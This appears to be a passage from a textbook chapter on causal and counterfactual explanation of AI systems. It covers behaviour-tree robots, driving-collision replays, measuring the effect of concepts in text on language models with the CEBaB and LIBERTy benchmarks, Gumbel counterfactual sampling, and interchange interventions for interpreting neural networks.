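Drawing these models by hand takes time, but some robots run on programs regular enough for software to do most of the drawing. One such program is the behaviour tree, which is arranged as a branching diagram and is common in robotics and computer games. At intervals the controller sends a signal, called a tick, down from the root. Each leaf that receives the tick checks a condition or carries out an action, then returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running, while a fallback node stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running.

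Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, build a causal model from such a tree:

1. Give each node a variable for whether it ran and another for what it reported. Give each action node a third variable, for the action it chose.
2. Take arrows and equations from the rules of the tree. In a sequence, for example, the second child runs only if the first succeeded.
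3. Add what an engineer knows about the surroundings: which facts each leaf reads, which it can change, and how these facts affect one another.
4. Make a new copy of a fact when a leaf may have changed it, so that a leaf that reads and rewrites the same fact does not create a loop.
5. Where a leaf needs an equation, run the leaf's own code on the altered values.

One example is a robot that runs a memory exercise in which it presents a sequence of items and a person repeats it. The person makes a mistake, the robot ends the exercise, and a carer asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead. The method restores the logged state at that moment and finds all the variables upstream of the decision in the causal model. It changes each one in turn, runs the model forward, and keeps every change that makes the robot repeat the sequence. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger sets,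 up to a limit. The answer might be that the person's frustration was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or below. The carer can then ask why the frustration was 0.8, and the explanation may involve an earlier time step.

The results are valid according to the model, and minimal if distance is the number of variables changed. The search can return every explanation of the smallest size, rather than only the first it finds, because it covers a limited number of variables and divides continuous ones into steps. This would be infeasible for a photograph, which has too many variables.

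The search can return variables that are not actual causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense. For our first car, it would return the two detections as a pair, which agrees with their definition. For the car with the backup, no single change stops the braking, and every pair of changes that does includes the radar's detection, although the radar did not trigger the braking. This happens because the search changes variables but never holds one at its actual value. Fallback nodes work like our backup, so the search will often differ from the definition in this way. Someone who wants to prevent the braking next time needs to know about the radar, but including it could mislead an investigator who wants to know what triggered the braking.

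Love and colleagues tested the method by running a tree twice, changing one fact about the starting conditions between runs. Where the robot's behaviour differed, they asked for an explanation of the first difference and checked whether the changed fact was among the answers. They did this on 450 randomly generated combinations of trees and surroundings, and on a simulated memory exercise whose model had 177 variables and 406 arrows.

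| Test | Pairs of runs | Behaviour differed | Changed fact among the answers | Answers per question: average (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 1,800 | 706 | 706 | 3.0 (27) |
| Memory exercise | 200 | 196 | 196 | 8.5 (38) |

The perfect score shows that the software works, but not how well it would do with real people whom the engineer had modelled badly. The runs differed in one fact, so changing that fact back restores the other behaviour, and a search that tries every change to a single fact should find it if the model is right. The model was right in this test because the simulated people followed the same rules. The test also doesn't penalise extra explanations. When the simulated person had no memory, the search returned 18 explanations on average, which is more than most carers would read. Love and colleagues suggest filtering them, but have not yet tried the method on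 users.

### Replaying an episode with one decision changed

Love and colleagues' method assumes that the tree and its surroundings involve no chance. But their simulated people varied at random in accuracy and speed, so the researchers fixed the random numbers in advance. Anyone who replays an episode with one decision changed needs to do something similar, or they will mix up the effect of the decision with the effect of chance.

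Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes 20 metres from a pedestrian on a wet road and hits her. The car needs 30 metres to stop on a wet road and 15 on a dry one. Braking half a second earlier, at 27.5 metres, would not have saved her, but braking a full second earlier, at 35 metres, would have. We can find this by replaying the episode in a simulator with the road kept wet. If the simulator instead chooses the weather afresh each time, and four days in five are dry, a car that brakes half a second earlier stops in time in 80% of replays. This is not evidence that braking earlier would have helped, because in all of those replays the road is dry and the car would have stopped in time anyway.

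The replay follows Pearl's three steps, using the logs as evidence about the chance events. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) uses this kind of counterfactual reasoning to explain, after a robot has finished a task, what it did.

In a simulator, one can recover the chance events by reusing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its whole series of random numbers. This fails if the new decision makes the program draw one extra random number, because every later event then gets the wrong one. It is safer to tie each random number to a particular event at a particular time. On a real road there is no seed, and some of the chance events were never observed. For example, if no warning sounded, we can't tell from the logs how quickly this driver would have reacted to one.

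Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Use in Autonomous Embodied Systems*, use replays to study who caused a collision. They built a simulated driving system from about 200 causal variables, grouped into modules for planning, steering, motor control and the physics of colliding bodies. In their example, a red car pulls out to overtake a blue one, a green car coming the other way then speeds up, and the red and green cars collide head-on. They replayed the scene without the overtaking, without the speeding up, and without either, and no collision happened in any of the three replays.

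Both actions were therefore necessary, and the but-for test identifies both. In our example of the two detectors, by contrast, either event was enough. Howard and Kunze do not claim that the replays settle who was at fault. The green car's driver sped up after the red car had begun to overtake, which counts against the green car's driver. But the red car's driver overtook without allowing for oncoming traffic, and a hill that hid one car from the other might excuse either driver. Their single invented collision shows that the method can run, but it doesn't measure how often the method would be right.

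A replay must also specify how the other drivers would have responded. If the red car had stayed in its lane, the green car's driver might have sped up more, or not at all. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, estimates what each driver was trying to achieve, then uses simulated alternatives to test whether one driver's action was necessary for another's. An earlier version of the method, without those estimates, outperformed standard methods for learning causal graphs from driving data. The later version scored about the same but can represent more.

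### What the logs have to contain

The accuracy of a replay depends on the record it starts from. Love and colleagues log every change to a fact about the robot or its surroundings, along with each node's output and selected action. Logging every change in a car with 200 variables, updated many times a second, would soon fill its storage. Howard and Kunze therefore let the designer choose which variables to record, and the equations can recompute many of the others. Recomputing a neural network's output requires keeping the image it received and the exact version of its parameters, since a later version may label the same image differently.

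The causal graph can show which data are safe to leave out. In one of Kacianka's designs, a decision by Uber affects both the software and the emergency brake, and both affect the car's path. To isolate the effect of the software, it is enough to know either Uber's decision or the state of the brake. If a variable has no influence on the outcome, a company can justify not storing it, which matters for sensitive data such as a person's religion.

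But this means deciding what to record before anything has gone wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model drawn in advance can guide monitoring only for failures that someone expected. For other failures, investigators have to start with whatever records exist and build the model afterwards.

### Faults inside a component and gaps in the diagram

In Kacianka's model of the Uber crash, the car's software is a single yes-or-no variable. Setting it to "yes" prevents the crash, so the model correctly identifies the software as one of the causes, but it cannot show why the software misclassified a woman with a bicycle. A more detailed model helps with human-written code, and most of Howard and Kunze's variables come from simple operations such as sums and products. A neural network also consists of simple operations, but its units have no labels showing what they represent. Investigating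 further requires changing the image the network received or the network's activations, which brings back the problems of high dimensionality.

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes a system in which each subsystem explains its own errors. A monitor around each subsystem checks whether its output is reasonable, and the subsystems communicate in a common symbolic language. A monitor for the vision system might flag an object whose label changed from vehicle to bicycle and back within a few seconds. When the subsystems' outputs conflict, a synthesizer reconciles their explanations in a tree of arguments. Users can query the tree for the support behind a conclusion and for counterfactual explanations.

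Such a monitor could catch a bad label before the car acts on it, whereas a causal model consulted after the crash cannot. But it explains only why the label is suspect, not what in the network produced it. A counterfactual about the arguments, such as removing the radar's report, may change the synthesizer's conclusion, but it shows what the car would have done only if the car acts on that conclusion.

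An explanation that follows the design diagram will also miss any interaction the diagram omits. Love and colleagues show this with a small tree. If the engineer forgets to list one fact that a leaf can change, the search no longer finds explanations that depend on that change. Listing every fact for every leaf would avoid the omission but make the search much larger.

Some interactions are missing from a causal diagram because nobody designed them. Suppose our car's two detectors share a processor, and on a crowded street the camera network uses so much of the processor's time that the radar program responds late. The diagram has no arrow between the detectors, so an investigator who relies on it will look for a fault in the radar program and find none. To find the connection, she could run the car's actual computer on the recorded data with the camera network switched off. The radar program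 would then respond sooner than the causal model predicts. She would need a recording from a crowded street, because on an empty road the processor has time for both.

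## Measuring the effect of a concept in a text

A text doesn't divide into components that can each be given a variable, as a car does. The easiest thing to change is a single word. Removing items one at a time worked for location records because a visit to a cathedral means something by itself, but a word often doesn't. An applicant for a marketing job can convey her experience by writing "four years in marketing", listing her past posts, or naming the clients she won. Deleting "four" leaves "years in marketing", which suggests more experience. One phrase can also convey several facts, as "since leaving school in 2022" does about her education, age and experience.

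An employer who screens applications with a language model wants to know how an applicant's experience affected the model's output, however it was worded. Measuring this effect requires changing the concept, here the applicant's experience, and rewording the application to match.

### Average and individual effects

Suppose the model reads an applicant's statement x and outputs f(x), a list of three probabilities for the verdicts "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended". As with photographs, we suppose that a structural causal model produces the text from concepts, such as age and experience, and noise, which here covers everything else about the applicant and her way of writing. Let do(C = c′) stand for the intervention that sets concept C to the value c′. The average effect of changing C from c to c′ is

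E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E is the average over everyone whose statement the model might read. Goyal and colleagues proposed this measure in 2019. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, added a version for a single text:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = u] − f(x).

Here u is the noise behind this particular statement, so the individual effect requires Pearl's three steps.

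Our applicant is 40, has a master's degree and four years of experience, and holds no professional certificate. We want to know what the model would have output if she had had fifteen years of experience. Suppose it gives these probabilities:

| Statement | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, no certificate (actual) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 15 years, no certificate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
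| 15 years, certificate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If she would still have had no certificate, the individual effect is (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). If she would have gained one through the extra years, the effect is (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3), and her chance of "recommended" rises by three times as much.

An average can hide such differences between people. Suppose there is only one other applicant, who wants a junior post, and the same change has the effect (+0.1, 0, −0.1) for him. If the larger figure is right for her, the average effect is (−0.15, +0.05, +0.1). Judging by this average, more experience seems to help everyone modestly, but it would have hurt him.

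### Which other concepts should move

People often earn certificates at work, so the certificate depends on experience, as savings did on income. The total effect of experience therefore includes the effect it has through the certificate. Causal researchers call such a variable a mediator. Measuring only the direct effect requires holding the mediator fixed.

Age, by contrast, affects experience, because older applicants have had more time to work. The model may also respond to signs of age in the text. If we compared real statements that mention fifteen years of experience with real statements that mention four, we would also be comparing older people with younger ones. Age is then a confounder, a common cause of the concept and of something else that affects the output, so we have to keep it the same when we change the experience.

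Both rules are hard to follow in prose. Suppose our applicant wrote, "After four years, I am ready to lead my first team." Changing "four" to "fifteen" makes the sentence suggest a stalled career. Deleting the sentence avoids that impression but also removes her interest in leadership, and the model may respond to that omission.

### Rewriting, matching and erasing

One way to estimate the effect is to have a second language model rewrite the text. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, put the causal graph into the prompt and tell the rewriter to change one concept, hold its confounders fixed, and let its consequences vary. The estimated effect is the explained model's output on the rewritten text minus its output on the original. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses such estimates to check a model's explanations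 of its own outputs.

Matching involves searching existing texts for one that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original, instead of writing a new one. For our applicant, this might be a statement by another 40-year-old with a master's degree and fifteen years of experience. No match is perfect, so researchers usually average over several. Gat and colleagues report that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes a way to combine the two, in which the rewriter is shown matched texts as examples.

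Erasure changes the explained model's internal representation of a text rather than the text itself. LEACE, one such method, removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could extract from the representation, while changing the rest as little as possible. The estimated effect is the difference between the model's outputs before and after erasure. This requires access to the model's activations. It can estimate the effect of removing a concept, such as a patient's fever in a medical description, but not of changing its value, such as from four years of experience to fifteen.

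### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

Finding out which method works best requires knowing the right answers, but real texts don't come with a second version in which only one concept differs. Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write such versions of 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving everything else alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The resulting collection, CEBaB, has 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each text and gave it a star rating.

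CEBaB compares a model's responses with those of readers. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average. It raised the ratings given by BERT, an early language model trained to predict readers' ratings, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42 stars, so BERT's was about 45% larger.

Abraham and colleagues then compared published explanation methods with a crude form of matching, which picked another review with the same predicted values for all four concepts. Matching estimated the direction and size of the effects best overall. A year later, Gat and colleagues found that rewriting by a large language model gave even better estimates on the same reviews.

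### A benchmark with known equations

CEBaB's reference answers are only as accurate as its editors' guesses about what the reviewer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses equations instead of editors. It builds three artificial worlds, each with a structural causal model that produces concepts and a language model, GPT-4o, that turns them into text.

| Text | What the explained model predicts | Causal graph | Pairs of texts |
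|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a nurse | Experience of violence at work: none, verbal or physical | Seven concepts, such as department and seniority, affect the risk | 1,317 |
| Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes seven symptoms, and some of these affect one another | 932 |
| Job applicant's statement | One of three verdicts on the applicant | Gender, race and age affect education, which affects experience, certificates and other concepts | 998 |

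The nurses' graph is adapted from a published study of violence against nurses. The other two graphs draw on medical knowledge and employment statistics, but all the numbers in the equations are invented.

Our applicant could come from the third world. Its equations code education from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and experience from 0 (2 to 5 years) to 2 (11 to 25 years). An applicant has a certificate if

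0.15 × (education + experience) + noise

rounds to 1 or more. Suppose her noise term is 0.1. With a master's degree (2) and four years of experience (0), she gets 0.4 and has no certificate. Setting her experience to fifteen years (2) with the same noise gives 0.7, and now she has one. The third row of our table is therefore the right comparison for her. For somebody with the same record and a noise term of −0.2, the result would rise only from 0.1 to 0.4, and the second row would be right.

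The randomness in generating the text must also be held fixed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each at random according to calculated probabilities, so two statements could differ by chance as well as by experience. Toker and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that GPT-4o always picks the most probable token.

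A prompt containing only the concepts would give everyone who shares them the same rather bland statement. The researchers therefore add to each prompt a persona, with details such as the applicant's motives and a family anecdote, and a template, which is an outline taken from a real text. Both count as noise. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute its consequences, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same persona and template.

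### Two ways to score an explanation

An explanation method predicts the effect of each change, and the pairs of texts give the reference effect. Each effect is a list of numbers. The error distance averages the difference in the two lists' directions, the difference in their sizes, and the straight-line distance between them, so it is zero when the prediction matches the reference exactly.

Some methods produce importance scores on their own scale, so Toker and colleagues also check whether a method orders effects correctly. Gat and colleagues had proposed that every faithful explanation must rank one change above another only if the first has the larger effect. Scoring a method on this condition means taking two changes, subtracting one effect from the other, and checking whether the difference has the same sign as in the reference.

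Suppose our applicant's reference effects are (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3) for more experience and (−0.2, +0.05, +0.15) for a doctorate. The difference is (−0.2, +0.05, +0.15). If a method's estimates differ by (−0.1, +0.15, −0.05), two of the three signs agree and its order-faithfulness for this pair is 0.67. Guessing the signs would score about 0.5.

Gat and colleagues proved that approximate counterfactuals always meet their condition, but the proof assumes that these counterfactuals give the right output on average, which a rewriter can't guarantee. They also proved that a hidden confounder can mislead any method that uses only observed data.

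### How the methods scored

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen) on the tasks and gave the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. They tested eight methods: rewriting, five kinds of matching, LEACE, and a method that only ranks concepts by overall importance. The table gives average scores for the seven that explain a model's behaviour on individual texts.

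| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by exact predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (medical posts and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

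The best method trains a network to predict the verdict, then looks for texts that the network represents similarly. This probably works because the network learns to keep information that matters for the verdict, such as education, and discard information that doesn't, such as a family anecdote.

Matching's lead over rewriting is less reliable than the averages suggest. The matching network is a DeBERTa model trained on the task, and so is one of the five explained models. Matching has an error of 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o assesses job applications, rewriting has the smaller error, 0.43 against 0.50 for matching. An auditor of a large commercial model should therefore expect matching to be much less accurate than its average error indicates.

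Rewriting's order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what guessing would give, but it combines quite different results, from 0.71 for DeBERTa on the nurses' interviews to 0.10 for Llama on the medical posts. The Llama score may be so far below chance because of ties. If neither of two rewrites changes Llama's output, the difference between their effects is zero, which can't match a positive or negative sign.

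Even the better methods can miss an influential concept. According to the reference effects, the concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's verdicts on applicants were experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, experience and age, and rewriting listed education, experience and socioeconomic status, so an auditor who relied on either list would have overlooked race.

The pairs of texts also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, and think the likely reason is safety training by the two models' developers. The evidence for this is mixed. On the nurses' interviews, GPT-4o responded more to race than any other model did. Llama responded weakly to every concept in those interviews, including the nurse's department, which suggests a general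 lack of response. Neither model had seen training examples from these invented worlds, so neither could have learned the effects in the equations.

### Why rewriting lost its lead

Rewriting did best on CEBaB's restaurant reviews but not on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way CEBaB's right answers were made. People wrote them by changing only a few words of each review, and a language model asked for a rewrite does the same. A high score on CEBaB may therefore show that language models edit like people, not that they estimate causal effects well. LIBERTy's right answers come from equations that the rewriting model has never been given. Matching has an advantage on LIBERTy because its candidates come from those same equations.

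In our applicant's case, for example, the prompt can specify that certificates may depend on experience, but not where the threshold lies or that her noise term is 0.1 rather than −0.2. In the restaurant graph, no concept affects another, so leaving the rest of the review unchanged is correct.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately from the other differences between the benchmarks. LIBERTy's texts are over 300 words long, while the reviews are short. GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the reference counterfactuals, whereas the rewriter was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model with its own style. A newer model might do better, but better instructions seem to help little. On the job applications, four prompts with different instructions about what to hold fixed gave errors of 0.54 to 0.59 for the three trained models, compared with about 0.28 for the best matching method.

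### What artificial texts can show

The equations do not describe real careers or diseases, and no applicant wrote the statements. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to be faithful to the model, whether the model learned true causes, invented ones or accidental correlations. For that purpose, it is enough to know exactly what changed between two texts. In a sample checked by 13 people, the texts conveyed 94% of the intended concept values, and the raters gave the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for how likely the same person was to have written them in a parallel world.

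The reply justifies using the benchmark to measure a method's errors on these texts. It does not show that the method with the smallest errors on them would also do best on real texts. The reversal between CEBaB and LIBERTy is a reason to doubt that it would, since the ranking changed with the texts and the graph. Anyone who wants to explain a hospital's model would still have to test the methods on texts close to the hospital's own records.

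The sample also shows a weakness in the reference effects. For job applications, only 85% of the concept values came through in the text, and changing a concept that the text doesn't convey can't properly affect the model. GPT-4o also makes changes that nobody asked for. In one pair that Toker and colleagues print, the only concept that differs is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams. Any benefit from that addition counts as an effect of socioeconomic status. This is correct by the benchmark's definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the text, but it isn't what most people would mean by the effect of socioeconomic status.

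### When the explained model samples its output

So far, the model being explained has assigned fixed probabilities to a short list of verdicts. A model that generates its answer by sampling tokens may give different answers to the same input, so a change in the answer may not be due to the change in the input.

Suppose a model writes a one-word verdict on a job applicant, with a 40% probability of "interview" and a 60% probability of "reject", and it writes "reject". If the applicant had fifteen years of experience, the probabilities would be 55% for "interview" and 45% for "reject". To tell whether the added experience would have changed this verdict, we have to keep the random noise the same, because a fresh run would mix the effect of the change with the effect of chance.

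Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this by treating the model as a structural causal model with explicit noise. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a raw score ℓ(w), called a logit, for every possible token w. One can sample from the model by adding random noise U(w) to each logit and taking the token with the highest total:

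next token = the w that maximises ℓ(w) + U(w).

If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)), this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. All the randomness is in U. To get a counterfactual, one keeps U fixed, changes the input or the model, and again picks the token with the highest total.

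For our applicant, more experience raises the share of noise values that lead to "interview" from 40% to 55%, and every value that led to "interview" before still does. The extra 15 points come from the 60 that led to "reject", so the chance that more experience would have turned her rejection into an interview is 15/60, or 25%. If the model had originally written "interview", adding experience with the same noise would never have changed the result, whereas a fresh run with more experience and new noise would have rejected her 45% of the time.

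Usually nobody has recorded the noise, so one has to infer it from the text:

1. At each position, compute the logits from the tokens before it.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appears there. It follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of exp(ℓ(w)) over all tokens.
3. Draw a total for every other token, on condition that it stays below the first.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.

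The changed model then generates text from the beginning using this noise, with new noise for any text past the end of the original. Many noise values could have produced the same original text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals.

The answer also depends on what we assume about the sampling. Suppose the verdicts are "reject", "waiting list" and "interview", with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and more experience would change them to 20%, 30% and 50%. A program could draw a random number between 0 and 1, add up the probabilities in that order, and return the verdict at which the total first exceeds the number. If an applicant was put on the waiting list, her number was between 0.4 and 0.7. With more experience, numbers from 0.2 to 0.5 mean "waiting list" and higher ones mean "interview", so she would have got an interview with probability 2/3. If the program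 lists "waiting list" first, her number was below 0.3 and she would certainly have stayed on the waiting list. Both programs give the same probabilities, so we can't tell them apart from ordinary runs, just as trials couldn't settle the case of the doctor's two treatments.

Gumbel noise at least doesn't depend on the order of the list. Ravfogel and colleagues defend it as simple and well established in models of how people choose, and they discuss alternatives. For an engineered system, one could also look up how the software samples, which isn't possible for a patient's response to a treatment.

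They used the method to look for side effects of changes to a model. In one test, they edited the parameters of GPT2-XL, an early language model, to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then asked how 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris would have read if the edited model had generated them with the same noise. Only 55% of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome. In some, much more than the city changed. For example, a sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308 became one saying that Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

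Some of this may be a side effect of the edit, and some may come from associations the model already had between Rome and popes. Holding the noise fixed rules out chance as the cause of the difference, but the two texts can still diverge, because each token depends on those before it and one different word can change everything that follows.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing. It recovers noise from an existing text and reuses it when a language model generates a counterfactual version. A setting controls how closely the new text follows the original. The recovered noise belongs to a model used in place of the student, who doesn't choose words by adding Gumbel noise to logits. The counterfactual is therefore only as good as the model's approximation of how the student writes.

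## Counterfactual changes inside the network

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. It might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a, or all three in one step. We can't find out which by changing the digits, because every method gives the same sum. Changing the inputs shows us what the output depends on, but to learn how the network computes it, we have to change the numbers the network produces along the way.

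Those numbers are easy to obtain. As a Stanford AI Lab post points out, anyone with a copy of a network can trace each operation it performs, but they can't tell from the list of operations whether the model is fair or safe to use. For that, they need a description in terms people understand and a test of whether the network works that way.

### Swapping part of one run into another

Suppose we think our network computes a + b first, and that one hidden unit carries the result. An interchange intervention tests this:

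1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where it outputs 15, and record the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that unit with the recorded activation and let the network finish.
4. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. The unit should now carry 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 2 = 3, while c is still 3, so the output should be 12.

An output of 12 is evidence for the hypothesis. If the output stays at 6, the swap made no difference. If it is 15, the unit probably carries the sum of all three digits.

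But this pair of inputs is a poor test, because each digit in the second input is 3 higher than in the first, so a unit that carried b + c or a + c would also give 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the predicted output is 13 if the unit carries a + b, 16 if it carries b + c, and 15 if it carries a + c. A good test therefore uses many pairs, including some for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

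Mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, uses the same kind of swap to measure how much of an effect passes through a unit. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output by 9. To find the indirect effect, which passes through our unit, we change only the unit, and the output rises from 6 to 12, an increase of 6. To find the direct effect, we change the input but keep the unit at its old value, and the output becomes 3 + 6 = 9, an increase of 3. The two effects add up to 9 here, but they may not in a network whose parts interact.

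These figures show that the unit affects the output, but not what its value represents, since a unit carrying a + c would also have had an indirect effect of 6. The Stanford AI Lab treats mediation analysis as a special case with only three variables in a chain: the input, an intermediate variable, and the output. A more detailed hypothesis also specifies what the intermediate variable means and how the network uses it.

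### Matching a network to a simpler model

Our hypothesis is itself a small structural causal model with two equations, S = a + b and output = S + c. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind these tests. Its central idea is that a network and an algorithm can have the same counterfactual behaviour. If they do, under some way of matching their variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

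Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the simpler model, and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates a state of the network into values of the simpler model's variables, and ω translates the intervention. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the simpler model. Both procedures must give the same result for every permitted intervention. For the adder, overwriting the unit and reading the output must give the same number as setting S to 9 and computing S + c.

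Few trained networks meet this condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. This score should be compared with a baseline, the score from swapping a unit that does nothing. If we pick digits from 0 to 9 at random, two inputs have the same a + b 6.7% of the time, so the baseline is 6.7%. For a task with yes-or-no answers, it may be about 50%.

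A network can be right on every ordinary input and still score badly on the swaps, because it solves the task differently from the way the hypothesis describes. An engineer who needs the network to work in a particular way can carry out the swaps during training. She adjusts the parameters until inserting the unit's activation for 4 + 5 into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12. The Stanford AI Lab calls this interchange intervention training.

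### Where the hypothesis comes from

Researchers use their knowledge of the subject matter to propose the simpler model. Someone who learned column addition at school might look for a variable that records whether to carry a one. A linguist studying verbs might look for one that records whether the subject is singular or plural. The swaps can provide evidence against these hypotheses, but researchers have to come up with better ones themselves.

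One of the most studied examples tests a hypothesis from psychology. Psychologists show a child or an animal two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Geiger and colleagues describe tests of this algorithm on neural networks that had learned the task. Researchers could not find groups of units that carried the answers for the two pairs, but they found the answers after rotating the activations, which means describing each state by new coordinates that mix several units.

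Our adder can show why a rotation helps. Suppose it has two hidden units, and their activations are

first = (a + b) + 3c,  second = (a + b) − 3c.

It adds twice the first to the second and divides the result by three, which gives a + b + c. The table shows what happens when we swap different things from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3).

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
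| (1, 2, 3), unchanged | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6), unchanged | 27 | −9 | 15 |
| Swap the first unit | 27 | −6 | 16 |
| Swap the second unit | 12 | −9 | 5 |
| Swap the average of the two | 18 | 0 | 12 |

The average of the two units carries a + b, though neither unit does alone. We swap the average by changing it from 3 to 9 while keeping the difference between the units the same. On a graph with one axis for each unit, we measure the average along a line at 45 degrees to both axes.

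In this case we knew the equations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that the way people use a network already settles what its inputs and outputs mean, whereas the meaning of anything in between has to come from experiments. Distributed alignment search automates the experiments:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates may carry the variable. Keep the network's parameters fixed.
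2. Start with an arbitrary rotation. For a pair of inputs, rotate both sets of activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Use the hypothesis to work out the correct output after the swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to make that output more probable.
4. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the search.

The search can find a variable spread over thousands of units. But because it is trained to make the hypothesis succeed, it may do this in a way that has little to do with how the network normally works.

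### Causes that a single swap misses

A network may hold the same information in more than one place. Suppose our adder stores a + b in two units and uses the larger value. If we set one unit to zero, the network uses the other, so the output doesn't change. If we tested the units only one at a time, we would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Swapping does a little better. The network uses the larger of the two units' sums, so swapping a new sum into one unit works only when it is at least as large as the old sum in the other. With random digits, swapping either unit alone therefore scores about 53%, which looks like weak support even though the hypothesis is exactly right. Swapping both together scores 100%.

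The car with two pedestrian detectors had the same structure, but an engineer's diagram showed both detectors. A trained network comes with no such diagram, so a researcher has to search for duplicates. A layer of 4,096 units has more than eight million pairs, and the copies may be in different layers or spread across many units. Aaron Mueller raised the problem of missed causes for this whole line of research in his 2024 paper *Missed causes and ambiguous effects*. Other researchers have found signs that when someone removes a component from a language model, later components take over some of its work. A small drop in performance after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the removed component was idle.

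### States that no input produces

A swap combines parts of two runs, and that combination may never occur in a real run. In our example with two units, swapping the average produced activations of 18 and 0. The input (4, 5, 3) produces the same activations, so the swap put the network in a normal state. But if the network only ever received digits in ascending order, a + b couldn't exceed 6 when c is 3, and no real input would produce that state.

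This could matter if a later unit responds only when the second unit is positive, which never happens with ascending digits. Swapping the average from a run on (7, 8, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3) sets the second unit to 6, which turns on the later unit. If that unit then disturbs the output, a correct hypothesis will appear to fail. In another network, a normally silent unit might happen to produce the predicted output, making a wrong hypothesis appear to succeed.

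Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to swap activations between runs without creating states the network does not normally produce. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), with one run at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They prove that, with enough swaps, this happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

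Changing activations inside a network can move them away from their usual distribution. This happened with each of three common methods that were measured, including distributed alignment search. Some published experiments deliberately go further, multiplying an activation by as much as 15.

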